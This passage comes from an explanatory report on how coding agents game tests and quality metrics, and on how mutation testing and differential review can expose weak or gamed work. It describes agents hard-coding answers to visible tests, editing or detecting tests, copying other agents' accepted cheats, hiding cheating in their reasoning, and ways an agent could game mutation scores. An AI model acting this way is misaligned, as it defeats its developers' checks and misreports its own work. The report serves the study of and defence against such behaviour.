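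A direct test would have agents make the same long series of changes to programs written with complexity feedback and to programs written without it. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark of this kind. It would use specifications that models have not seen before, and record how often the changes work and how much they cost. They argue that existing benchmarks are too short for good structure to show a benefit.

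The test would be more informative with a third version of each program, with the single-use helpers inlined again. If later changes failed more often or cost more on that version, the splits would have been worth making even though they removed no decisions. If the inlined version did just as well, the benefit would have to come from the branches that agents removed, and the rest of the fall in erosion would have been cosmetic. Human programmers should make some of the changes too, since they can't search a codebase as quickly as an agent, and splitting the code into small pieces may help them more or less than it helps agents.

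## Do agents cheat on purpose when passing the tests is the goal?

Agents sometimes cheat on purpose. In several experiments, they broke an explicit rule to pass a test, and some wrote beforehand that they shouldn't. But outright cheating seems to explain only a small part of the code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones. More often, the agent built only what the visible tests check, or couldn't build the rest.

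Researchers can learn more about whether agents cheat on purpose from test pass rate than from coverage, lint or complexity. Developers most often train and grade coding agents on pass rate, so researchers know what the incentive was. They can also write explicit rules and set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

### Three ways to pass with wrong code

Suppose the shop gives an agent the full price list and asks it to write `fee`. Delivery costs 5, but is free for members and for orders of at least 50. The agent can see two tests, which check non-members' orders of 60 and 10. Three held-out tests check an order of 70, a member's order of 10, and an order of exactly 50.

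| Program | Visible: 60 | Visible: 10 | Held-out: 70 | Held-out: 10, member | Held-out: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free only if the total is exactly 60 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Free from 50 upwards, members ignored | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Free above 50 and for members | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All three wrong programs pass both visible tests. The one that looks for a total of exactly 60 is explicit cheating, because it detects a test case instead of applying the price list. The one that ignores members applies a real rule but leaves out a requirement that no visible test checks, which is narrow building to the tests. The last is a small case of plain inability, because the agent tried to cover every requirement and got one wrong.

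The last two programs each fail one of the three held-out tests, so their scores are identical. Telling them apart requires reading the code and sometimes running another experiment.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a held-out test did all three in one query. The researchers then calculated:

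gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between the two scores. Models that scored better on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. The models date from around the start of 2026, so current ones may do better.

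The gap was larger on bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

The researchers call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but a program written without cheating can have one too. Suppose a database handles each of three features correctly in 90% of real uses, and the visible tests happen to cover only cases that work. It passes every visible test. If the faults are independent, it passes a held-out test that combines all three features only about 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 27 points.

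The clearest case of cheating came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test. It then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked them up, which is hard to see as an attempt to write a compiler. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

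Codex was only partly responsible for the final choice. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A separate search program compared the candidates and kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share the information that a combined query needed. The researchers don't regard this as deliberate.

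Human supervision doesn't prevent agents from building only what their tests check, either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under continuous human supervision, using a well-known collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. The original collection contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had been checking for this.

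### Would more visible tests help?

Adding tests for combined features should narrow the gap if an agent builds only what the tests check, but it won't help much if the agent can't build the combinations. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added such tests while keeping the held-out tests the same.

The results were mixed. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could handle combined queries once it had a reason to. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap widened by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

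The researchers suggest that the extra compiler tests made conflicting demands on closely connected code, but they don't test that explanation. It's also impossible to tell from the gap alone whether more agents memorised answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more visible tests always produce a better program.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a different design to rule out inability as an explanation. It changed the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. Some tasks had one wrong expected answer, as if a test for `fee` required a result of 5 for an order of 60. Others had two tests that required different results for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any wrong test. An agent that passed had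 almost certainly taken a shortcut.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one test expected a wrong answer, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles where one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test inputs, or interfered with how the program compared results. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's used a wider range of methods.

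These rates are now out of date, but they still show that instructions affect how often models cheat. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% when told to stop and report a bad test. The same change cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. The models can evidently avoid cheating, but when they did cheat, they may have misjudged which of two conflicting demands the user cared about more. On the software projects, where a bad test is easier to mistake for a clue about what the maintainers want, stricter instructions only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

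Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero, but it also made agents do worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their ordinary performance and stopped them from passing by editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also note that most of the few passes with hidden tests came from agents writing code to tolerate unexpected demands, so a pass isn't conclusive proof of cheating even when the tests are hidden.

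### Newer models

Later results don't show a steady improvement. The summary *Reward Hacking* reports that on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time by default and 37.5% when instructed not to. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20%. All Things How, a technology site, gives 45% and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. The default rate was therefore about the same for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the instruction reduced cheating much more in Opus 4.7.

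Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheatBench* that impossible tasks can be a misleading test of cheating, because an agent that finds a broken test may repair it and say so, which some users would welcome. Their tasks therefore look difficult but possible, and offer a way to cheat. In the software tasks, agents had to fix a bug from its description. The project's history contained the finished fix, and searching for it counted as cheating. The table shows the share of software tasks on which each agent searched for the fix at least once, and the agent's average cheating rate across ten kinds of task.

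| Model | Software tasks | Average, all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

A rate of zero here means only that the agent didn't take this opportunity to cheat. The rate also depends on the software that runs the model. Kimi K3's rate on the software tasks rose from 53% to 68% when the researchers replaced its maker's agent program with a general one.

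Cheating can also make a model's real ability hard to measure. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete, in human working time, ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. When the company behind Cursor reran a benchmark under stricter conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91% to 82%. The company found that pass rates fell more for newer models than for older ones, except among GPT models.

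Rates appear much lower in everyday work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's most frequent kind of misbehaviour appeared in about 0.25% of coding tasks drawn from its employees' work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the research group Transluce, which found that an agent seriously overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions examined. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a rate of test cheating. But cheating will be more common on a benchmark that always offers a chance to cheat than in ordinary work.

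### What training on pass rate teaches

The experiments so far tested models that had already been trained. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how cheating develops during training. They trained four small open models on difficult programming problems and rewarded them for passing tests. The test program had known weaknesses that let wrong code register as passing. A stricter checker ran the same tests without those weaknesses, but its results didn't affect the reward.

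The researchers counted code as cheating only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak checker and failed the strict one. In one version of the experiment, the instructions didn't mention the tricks, but the models had learned about them from documents earlier in training, and all four began to use them. In another version, the instructions described the tricks, and the models passed more and more tests on the weak checker while their score on the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

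This is strong evidence that rewarding test passes can teach a model to cheat. It doesn't show how often companies' own training has this effect, because the researchers made sure the models knew the tricks and that the tricks worked.

Some evidence comes from a commercial model, o3. Rogero describes a joint experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught versions of o3 that its grader would reward one thing and people wanted another. As training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader would reward. That fits the idea that the model pursues the score itself, rather than only repeating tricks that had worked before.

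### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using puzzles from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test was wrong. The instructions told agents not to edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to give up and explain if the task was impossible. Code with a general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest, which separates cheating from writing code that is too narrow.

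When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive it. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases.

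Seeing another agent's cheat succeed had an even bigger effect. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated, by how many accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

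Agents likely copied for two reasons. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and it also shows them how to pass. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first reason. But most agents still copied after reading that line, which suggests that seeing the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

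Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents and left all work unlabeled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

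Ranking companies by these results would be a mistake. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues showed agents examples of a different trick, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 52% to 85% of attempts, depending on the number of examples. GPT-5.5 copied it in under 1%.

### How much do these results say about purpose?

Agents sometimes say in their written reasoning that they intend to cheat. Rogero quotes OpenAI models in training that noticed a test checked only part of a program's behaviour. One planned to skip the real work and ended with "Let's hack." In *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven failed designs, it wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its skill, so it shouldn't look. It then opened the colleague's file, so ignorance of the rule can't explain what it did.

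*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, which makes their intent harder to judge. When asked later, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive.

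Training can also lead a model to write reasoning that doesn't match what it does. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four models without mentioning the tricks. In two of them, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of confirmed cheating, and in the other two it hid or disguised nearly all of it. Another model, trained with the tricks described, could still identify them as cheating but presented its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

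Experiments that change one condition are therefore better evidence than an agent's account of itself. Many more agents cheated with Vaid's added sentence, although it gave them no new skill and removed no rule. They were responding to what would count as success, and in that practical sense they cheated on purpose, whether or not anything in the model resembles a human intention to deceive.

### Do the results apply to coverage, lint and complexity?

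The findings about cheating on tests apply only in part to metrics such as coverage and complexity, because developers seldom train agents on those metrics. Training can corrupt scores other than test results, as Yao and colleagues' empty programs showed. But a trick that makes a failed test look like a pass doesn't raise coverage or lower complexity, so an agent that learned the trick in training would need a separate reason to game another metric.

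The cheating rates don't transfer either, because they come largely from tasks where honest work couldn't succeed or was very hard. An agent can usually reach 80% coverage honestly by writing more tests, and it can often fix a lint warning in a few lines. The rules are also less clear in most projects, which allow suppression comments and encourage small functions, whereas the impossible tasks prohibited the shortcuts. Even Wynter's agents, which deleted new features to get a clean report, weren't shown to have broken a rule as plain as "do not modify tests".

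A model can cheat in one setting and not in another. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Sol never looked for the finished fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in every creative writing task. A model that rarely cheats on tests may therefore still game a coverage gate.

Building only what the visible tests check is more likely to carry over, since it needs no intent to cheat. An agent that does this may also fix only what a linter reports, as Haiku did when Wynter's checker listed one broken call out of four. Vaid's results also suggest a risk from a team's existing code, which shows what the team has accepted. Vaid names shared repositories as one way for cheating to spread, and an agent that finds hollow tests or unexplained suppressions there may take them as permission, or as a method that works. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task in two copies of a project, one with such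 shortcuts already merged and one without.

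## Does mutation testing expose tests that run code without checking it?

Mutation testing usually exposes tests that run code without checking it. It plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail, and a test with no assertions rarely fails. But in studies of tests written by agents and language models, untested inputs were a bigger weakness than missing assertions. Mutation testing does not detect suppressed warnings, loose types or split functions, because those edits don't change the program's behaviour.

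### Six faults in `fee`

A mutation tool works in four steps:

1. It runs the tests on the original code. They must pass, because a test that already fails can't react to a new fault.
2. It makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different number or comparison. Each changed copy is a mutant.
3. It runs the tests on every mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives.
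4. It calculates the score:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − mutants that change no behaviour)

The table applies this to the shop's `fee` function. Suites A and B both call `fee(60, False)` and `fee(10, False)`, but only Suite B checks the results. The last two columns add one test at a time to Suite B.

| Change to `fee` | Suite A | Suite B | B, plus fee(50, False) = 0 | Also plus fee(10, True) = 0 |
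|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | Survives | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| 50 becomes 51 | Survives | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| "or" becomes "and" | Survives | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| The member condition disappears | Survives | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| 0 becomes 1 | Survives | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| 5 becomes 6 | Survives | Killed | Killed | Killed |
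| Mutation score | 0% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

Both suites have 100% coverage, so only the mutation score distinguishes them. The surviving mutants also show that Suite B lacks tests for an order of exactly 50 and for a small order from a member.

Mutation testing would also expose `test_checkout`, which checks only a mock and so still passes when the 0 in `fee` becomes 1. Excluding lines from the coverage report doesn't hide them from mutation testing, unless the mutation tool skips the same lines. When a comment excludes the untested `return 5` from the coverage report, the mutant that returns 6 still survives.

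A perfect score covers only the faults that the tool planted. Changing 50 to 49 would create a seventh mutant that survives all four tests, and a test such as fee(49, False) = 5 would kill it.

### Mutants that mislead

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them. The formula leaves them out. For example, if order totals are always whole numbers, changing "total >= 50" to "total > 49" has no effect. But if an order can total 49.50, the same change is a real fault, so a tool can't recognise an equivalent mutant from the edit alone.

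No method can identify every equivalent mutant, meaning one that behaves the same as the original code. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Tools count the ones they don't recognise as survivors, so if 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and unrecognised, even perfect tests score 90%.

A score can also be too high, because a mutant can be killed even when no test checks a result. Suppose the tool replaces `total` with None, Python's empty value. Python can't compare None with 50, so Suite A's calls crash, and its score rises from 0 out of 6 to 1 out of 7. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* points out that PIT, a mutation tool for Java, counts crashes like this as kills, so tests with no assertions can score above zero.

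### How well do agents' tests score?

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six agents written specifications for 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The agents never saw the programs. Another AI agent had made an average of 74 mutants per program, each intended to break a single requirement. A reference set of tests kills every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

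The table shows the average share of mutants that each agent's tests killed and the share of its tests that passed on the correct program. The last column shows how many of the reference tests passed on programs that the same agents wrote in a separate task.

| Model | Mutants killed | Tests that were valid | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
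| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Nearly all the tests that Opus 5, Astra and Sol wrote were correct, but the tests missed between 44% and 62% of the faults. The same agents could build mostly working programs from the specifications, so unclear specifications don't explain the missed faults. When Sol was given the finished program to experiment with, the share of faults its tests caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

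One cause was that the agents wrote too few tests. Sol's suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites, while Opus's were only 9% smaller. Another was that they tested each feature in its simplest form. For example, the code search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol missed the fault because it tested the command with a single file, while Opus used two and caught it.

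A few faults survived because the tests' checks were weak. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus wrote a test that requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the test ran the faulty code and passed, as Suite A would.

Adding more agents didn't help much. In a comparison on 12,130 mutants, Opus alone killed 54%, and Opus, Sol and Gemini together killed 59%.

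These results don't show that people would do better, because Egashira and colleagues had no human comparison group. A coding agent also wrote the reference tests, building on each project's existing tests. The mutants were unusually hard to catch, too. A typical program has 679 reference tests, but 73% of the mutants are each caught by only one.

Agents did better when they added tests to existing code. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had changed, across 271 tasks, and compared four sets of tests:

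| Tests | Mutants killed (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The test files that the agent edited, as they were before | 45.6% (41.1–50.1) |
| Only the tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% (63.7–72.5) |
| The same test files after the agent's edits | 79.7% (76.2–83.1) |
| Held-out tests | 77.1% (73.6–80.5) |

The held-out tests include those the projects' developers wrote for the same fixes. The agents' new tests alone caught fewer faults than the held-out tests, but the agents' complete test files caught about as many. The agents' tests also killed 102 mutants (5.2% of the total) that the held-out tests and the original versions of those tests had missed.

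The sample favours agents because it includes only fixes that passed the held-out tests and in which the agent also edited tests. But tests that check nothing couldn't have killed two thirds of the mutants, so agents in this setting were mostly writing tests that check something.

The 68% here and the 55% in *TestSuiteBench* aren't comparable because Goel and colleagues used an automatic tool that makes simple changes to code, while Egashira and colleagues selected faults that few tests would notice. A mutation score depends on the method that produced the mutants, so a team can't apply one tool's threshold to another tool's scores.

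### Untried inputs or missing checks?

A mutant can survive because no test used an input that reveals the fault, or because a test triggered a wrong result but didn't check it. An ordinary mutation score combines the two cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* measured them separately, using 14,320 test files that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The analysis covered the files with real tests that ran successfully, about 72% of the total.

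To measure whether tests checked results, the researchers changed what a function returned and looked only at changes that the tests reached, ignoring unexpected crashes. The tests detected 84% of these changes, so when a test reached a result, it usually checked it. The checks were weaker for objects, which bundle several values together. When the researchers changed an object's contents but kept its type, the tests detected only 53 of 163 changes. The tests also detected only 63% of cases where a function raised the wrong type of error.

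The choice of inputs was much worse. Although the tests tried both true and false more than 93% of the time when a function took a Boolean, they tried a missing value in only 35% of the places where one was possible, an empty value in 39% and a negative number in 24%. As a result, they rarely detected changes to error-handling code.

One test-generation tool in the experiment, Panta, did produce hollow tests, in 1,073 placeholder files whose only assertion was that true is true. These tests would pass on any mutant that could still run.

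A team could have a high score from PIT, a standard mutation tool, even if its tests barely check error handling. With the settings in this study, PIT made mutants for only 1.4% of the statements written to raise an error and 45% of the blocks that catch one. When the researchers wrote their own mutants for the statements that raise errors, the tests detected fewer than half of them.

An ordinary mutation tool has almost nothing to change in a block that catches an error and does nothing with it. This matters for agents because researchers found such swallowed errors, among other problems, in agent-written code.

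### Does a higher score mean that tests find more real bugs?

Planted faults are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real faults. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) that had once contained a real bug. They asked 11 language models, some in two modes, to write tests for both the buggy and the corrected version of each method. A set of tests counted as detecting the bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

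| Comparison | Branch coverage and real bugs found | Mutation score and real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Between models, correct code | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Within one model, correct code | Mostly below 0.2 | Below 0.4 |
| Faulty code | Weak | Not applicable |

Models whose tests killed more mutants also tended to find more real bugs, but branch coverage predicted this equally well. Mutation testing was therefore no better for choosing between models than branch coverage, which takes much less computation to measure. Both correlations are based on only 13 data points.

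Another version of the score ignores mutants in code the tests never ran. It is closer to a pure measure of checking, but its correlation with real bugs was only 0.49, which could be chance with so few data points. Tests can't find a bug in code they don't run, however careful their assertions are.

The weak result within each model comes from an indirect comparison. Each point was a random selection of 100 methods, with the tests one model had written for them. The model wrote only one set of tests for the correct version of each method, so two selections differed mainly in which methods they contained. The result shows that methods with higher mutation scores weren't reliably the ones where tests found the real bug. A team that has already chosen its agent can't learn from this what would happen if it improved the tests for the same method.

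Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests disagreed about whether mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults. Just and colleagues (2014) found that tests which detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. Papadakis and colleagues, whose analysis Zhao and colleagues repeated, found that this link largely disappears among test suites of equal size. Inozemtseva and Holmes had earlier found that the link between coverage and test effectiveness also weakens when suite size is controlled. But they measured effectiveness with mutants, so their study couldn't show whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults.

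Suite size made much less difference in the new study. When every suite had ten tests, the correlation between models was still 0.83. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the older studies built their suites by drawing tests at random from a whole project. A larger draw covers more of the project, so it catches more faults of every kind. When a language model writes 15 tests for one method and eight for another, the first method may just be more complicated.

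### Code that is already wrong

All of these encouraging results depend on the code having been correct when the model wrote its tests. Mutation testing can't help find a bug that is already there, because it requires tests that pass on the original code. A test that reveals the bug fails on that code, so the tool has to leave the test out.

Worse, tests that assert a bug's output can get a perfect score. Suppose an agent again writes its tests from the version of `fee` with the 0 and the 5 swapped. It asserts that delivery costs 5 for orders of 60 and 50, 5 for a member's order of 10, and nothing for a non-member's order of 10. All four assertions are wrong, but the tests pass and kill all six mutants of the swapped function, for a score of 100%.

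A high mutation score shows that tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but not that they check for the right behaviour. The remedy is to get the expected results from a source other than the code, such as the shop's price list. The agents in *TestSuiteBench* had to do this because they received only a specification.

### Turning survivors into better tests

A surviving mutant is more useful than a missing percentage point of coverage because it is a specific fault that the tests would miss. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured how well a language model can use surviving mutants to write better tests. One model writes an initial set of tests, and a mutation tool finds the mutants that survive them. A second model, called the critic, sees each surviving mutant and writes tests to kill it. The cycle repeats up to four times, but stops early if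 two rounds in a row kill no new mutants. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the original code.

The same model can write very different tests from the same instructions, which makes it hard to compare this loop with a single attempt at writing tests. On one module, five first attempts killed between 29 and 45 of 69 mutants. Otterson therefore saved each initial set of tests and measured only what the critic added to it. The plan was public before the experiment began.

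Across four Python modules with five runs each, the critic killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants (interval 59% to 94%). It killed 99% of them in one module and five of ten in every run of another. Some survivors may have been equivalent mutants, which Otterson didn't try to identify.

The evidence is promising but limited. Two of the four modules came from the author's own projects, and Otterson measured planted faults rather than real bugs.

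The trial also shows that a length limit on replies can distort comparisons between models. The limit cut off the longer replies of the critic from the same company as the model that wrote the tests, and the system recorded those rounds as failures. As a result, Otterson's first analysis found a very large advantage for a critic from a different company. Once Otterson fixed the problem, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The later experiment found a gap of 18 percentage points (interval 4 to 35), but more than half of the extra kills came from a single run in which the limit again cut off a reply.

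Kiele and colleagues asked language models to write better mutants. The models saw a short Python function with its tests and had to introduce a bug that those tests would miss. For Suite B, for example, dropping the member condition would be a good answer, but changing the 5 to a 6 would not, because the tests would catch it.

The researchers ran each surviving mutant against a much larger set of tests that the model hadn't seen, to confirm that the mutant was a real fault. The table shows how often a mutant passed the original tests but failed the larger set, on two collections of programming problems. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five they tried, and mutmut is an ordinary mutation tool for Python.

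| Source of the mutants | HumanEval, 164 problems | MBPP, 378 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Another 65 of the model's mutants passed the larger set of tests. One of the researchers read them all and judged 49 to be real faults that both sets had missed and nine to be equivalent to the original code.

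These functions were small, and many had only a few tests, so gaps were easy to find. An ordinary project has no larger set of tests to confirm that a mutant matters, so a person or another agent has to check. A percentage based on these mutants would be a poor measure of test quality, because the model writes them to survive. They are more useful for finding the next test to write than for deciding whether to accept a change.

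### The cost of running it

The main practical obstacle is time, because the tool may have to run the tests again for every mutant. If a project has 400 mutants and its tests take 30 seconds, a full run takes more than three hours. Kiele and colleagues needed nearly two hours to run mutmut on the 164 small functions in HumanEval. They note that calculating a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible.

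Many of those runs are wasted on mutants that any test would catch. Mutmut took about 54 seconds of computing for each confirmed gap it found in HumanEval. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini was much slower at producing each mutant, but it took only 37 seconds per confirmed gap when it could see the tests. Using a language model also costs money, though not much in Otterson's trial, where the same-company critic cost about 2.4 cents per additional kill and the other critic about 0.4 cents.

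A team can also mutate only the lines that a pull request changes, as diff coverage does. In the bug fixes that Goel and colleagues collected, mutmut could make about 14 mutants per fix on average. At 30 seconds per test run, those mutants would add about seven minutes to each check.

Mutating only changed lines can miss tests that an agent has weakened. If an agent removes the assertions from an old test, the code that test covers may not have changed. The tool then won't plant a fault there, so its results won't show that the test no longer checks anything. Teams that use this method would still need an occasional full run, or a separate check on edited tests.

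### Can agents game the mutation score?

Running code without checking its results is the easiest way to raise coverage, but it barely raises the mutation score. Agents could probably still game that score with other shortcuts, although there appears to be no published case of one doing so.

A test could detect the mutation tool instead of the fault. If it passes normally but fails whenever it detects signs of a mutation run, such as an unusual file path, it will kill every mutant without checking anything. Otterson names this as a risk that the trial's safeguards reduced but didn't rule out. An agent might plausibly try it, since it resembles the programs in the cheating experiments that recognise test inputs.

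An agent can also raise the score by labeling surviving mutants as equivalent, because the formula leaves out equivalent mutants and someone has to decide which those are. Suite B kills three of the six mutants of `fee`. If an agent labels the other three as equivalent, the score becomes three out of three, or 100%. This is much like excluding an untested line from coverage, and it can be just as hard to tell from an honest mistake.

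An agent can also raise the mutation score by writing tests that assert every detail of what the program does now. About a fifth of the mutants that mutmut could make in the agents' bug fixes changed a piece of text. If the text is an error message, a test may have to require its exact wording to kill the mutant, and then any later improvement to the message breaks the test. Such tests do check the code, so this isn't cheating. But they make the program harder to change, and they would also fail when someone fixed an existing bug.

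A gate that demands a 100% mutation score would make all of this more tempting. No legitimate test can kill an equivalent mutant, so the agent would often face a task it can't complete, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where many agents broke the rules. A lower threshold would help, as would letting the agent report mutants it believes are equivalent.

Teams can also keep some mutants hidden, as they do with held-out tests, or score the final tests with a different tool, as Mansur and colleagues did with their students' tests.

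### Degraded code that mutation testing misses

Mutation testing judges tests by whether they react to changes in behaviour, so it can't detect these edits:

- **Suppressed warnings.** A "noqa" comment doesn't affect how the program runs. The same tests kill the same mutants with or without it.
- **Loose types.** Declaring `total` as `Any` doesn't change what `fee` returns, so the score stays the same.
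- **Split functions.** If an agent moves the decisions in a large function into helpers, the tool can plant the same faults in their new locations. A sensible split and an arbitrary one will score about equally.

The score can be perfect even after an agent deletes a feature. If an agent removes the member condition from `fee` and the test for a member's order, four of the six mutants still apply, and the three remaining tests kill them all. The score is 100%, but members now pay for delivery on small orders.

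## Can comparing code before and after a change reveal what the metrics miss?

Comparing code before and after a change can reveal damage that coverage, lint and complexity scores don't show. It works best when the change wasn't supposed to affect the program's behaviour, because any difference in behaviour is suspicious. When a change is meant to alter behaviour, most differences are intended, and someone has to decide which ones aren't.

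Code can be compared before and after a change in two ways. Differential review checks the edits for signs of gaming, such as a new suppression comment or a deleted assertion. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports where their results differ. Several studies have measured how well differential testing works, but hardly any have measured differential review, even though only a review of the edits can find a newly suppressed warning.

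### Looking for suspicious edits

A differential review treats the two versions as text and has four steps:

1. List every line and file that the change adds, edits or deletes, including tests and settings files.
2. Pick out edits that can improve a score without improving the code, such as new suppressions, coverage exclusions, removed assertions, skipped tests and deleted files.
3. Set aside anything that only moved. Wynter's scoring program, for example, didn't count a file as removed if a file at least 50% similar had replaced it under a new name.
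4. Ask the agent or a person to justify each edit that remains.

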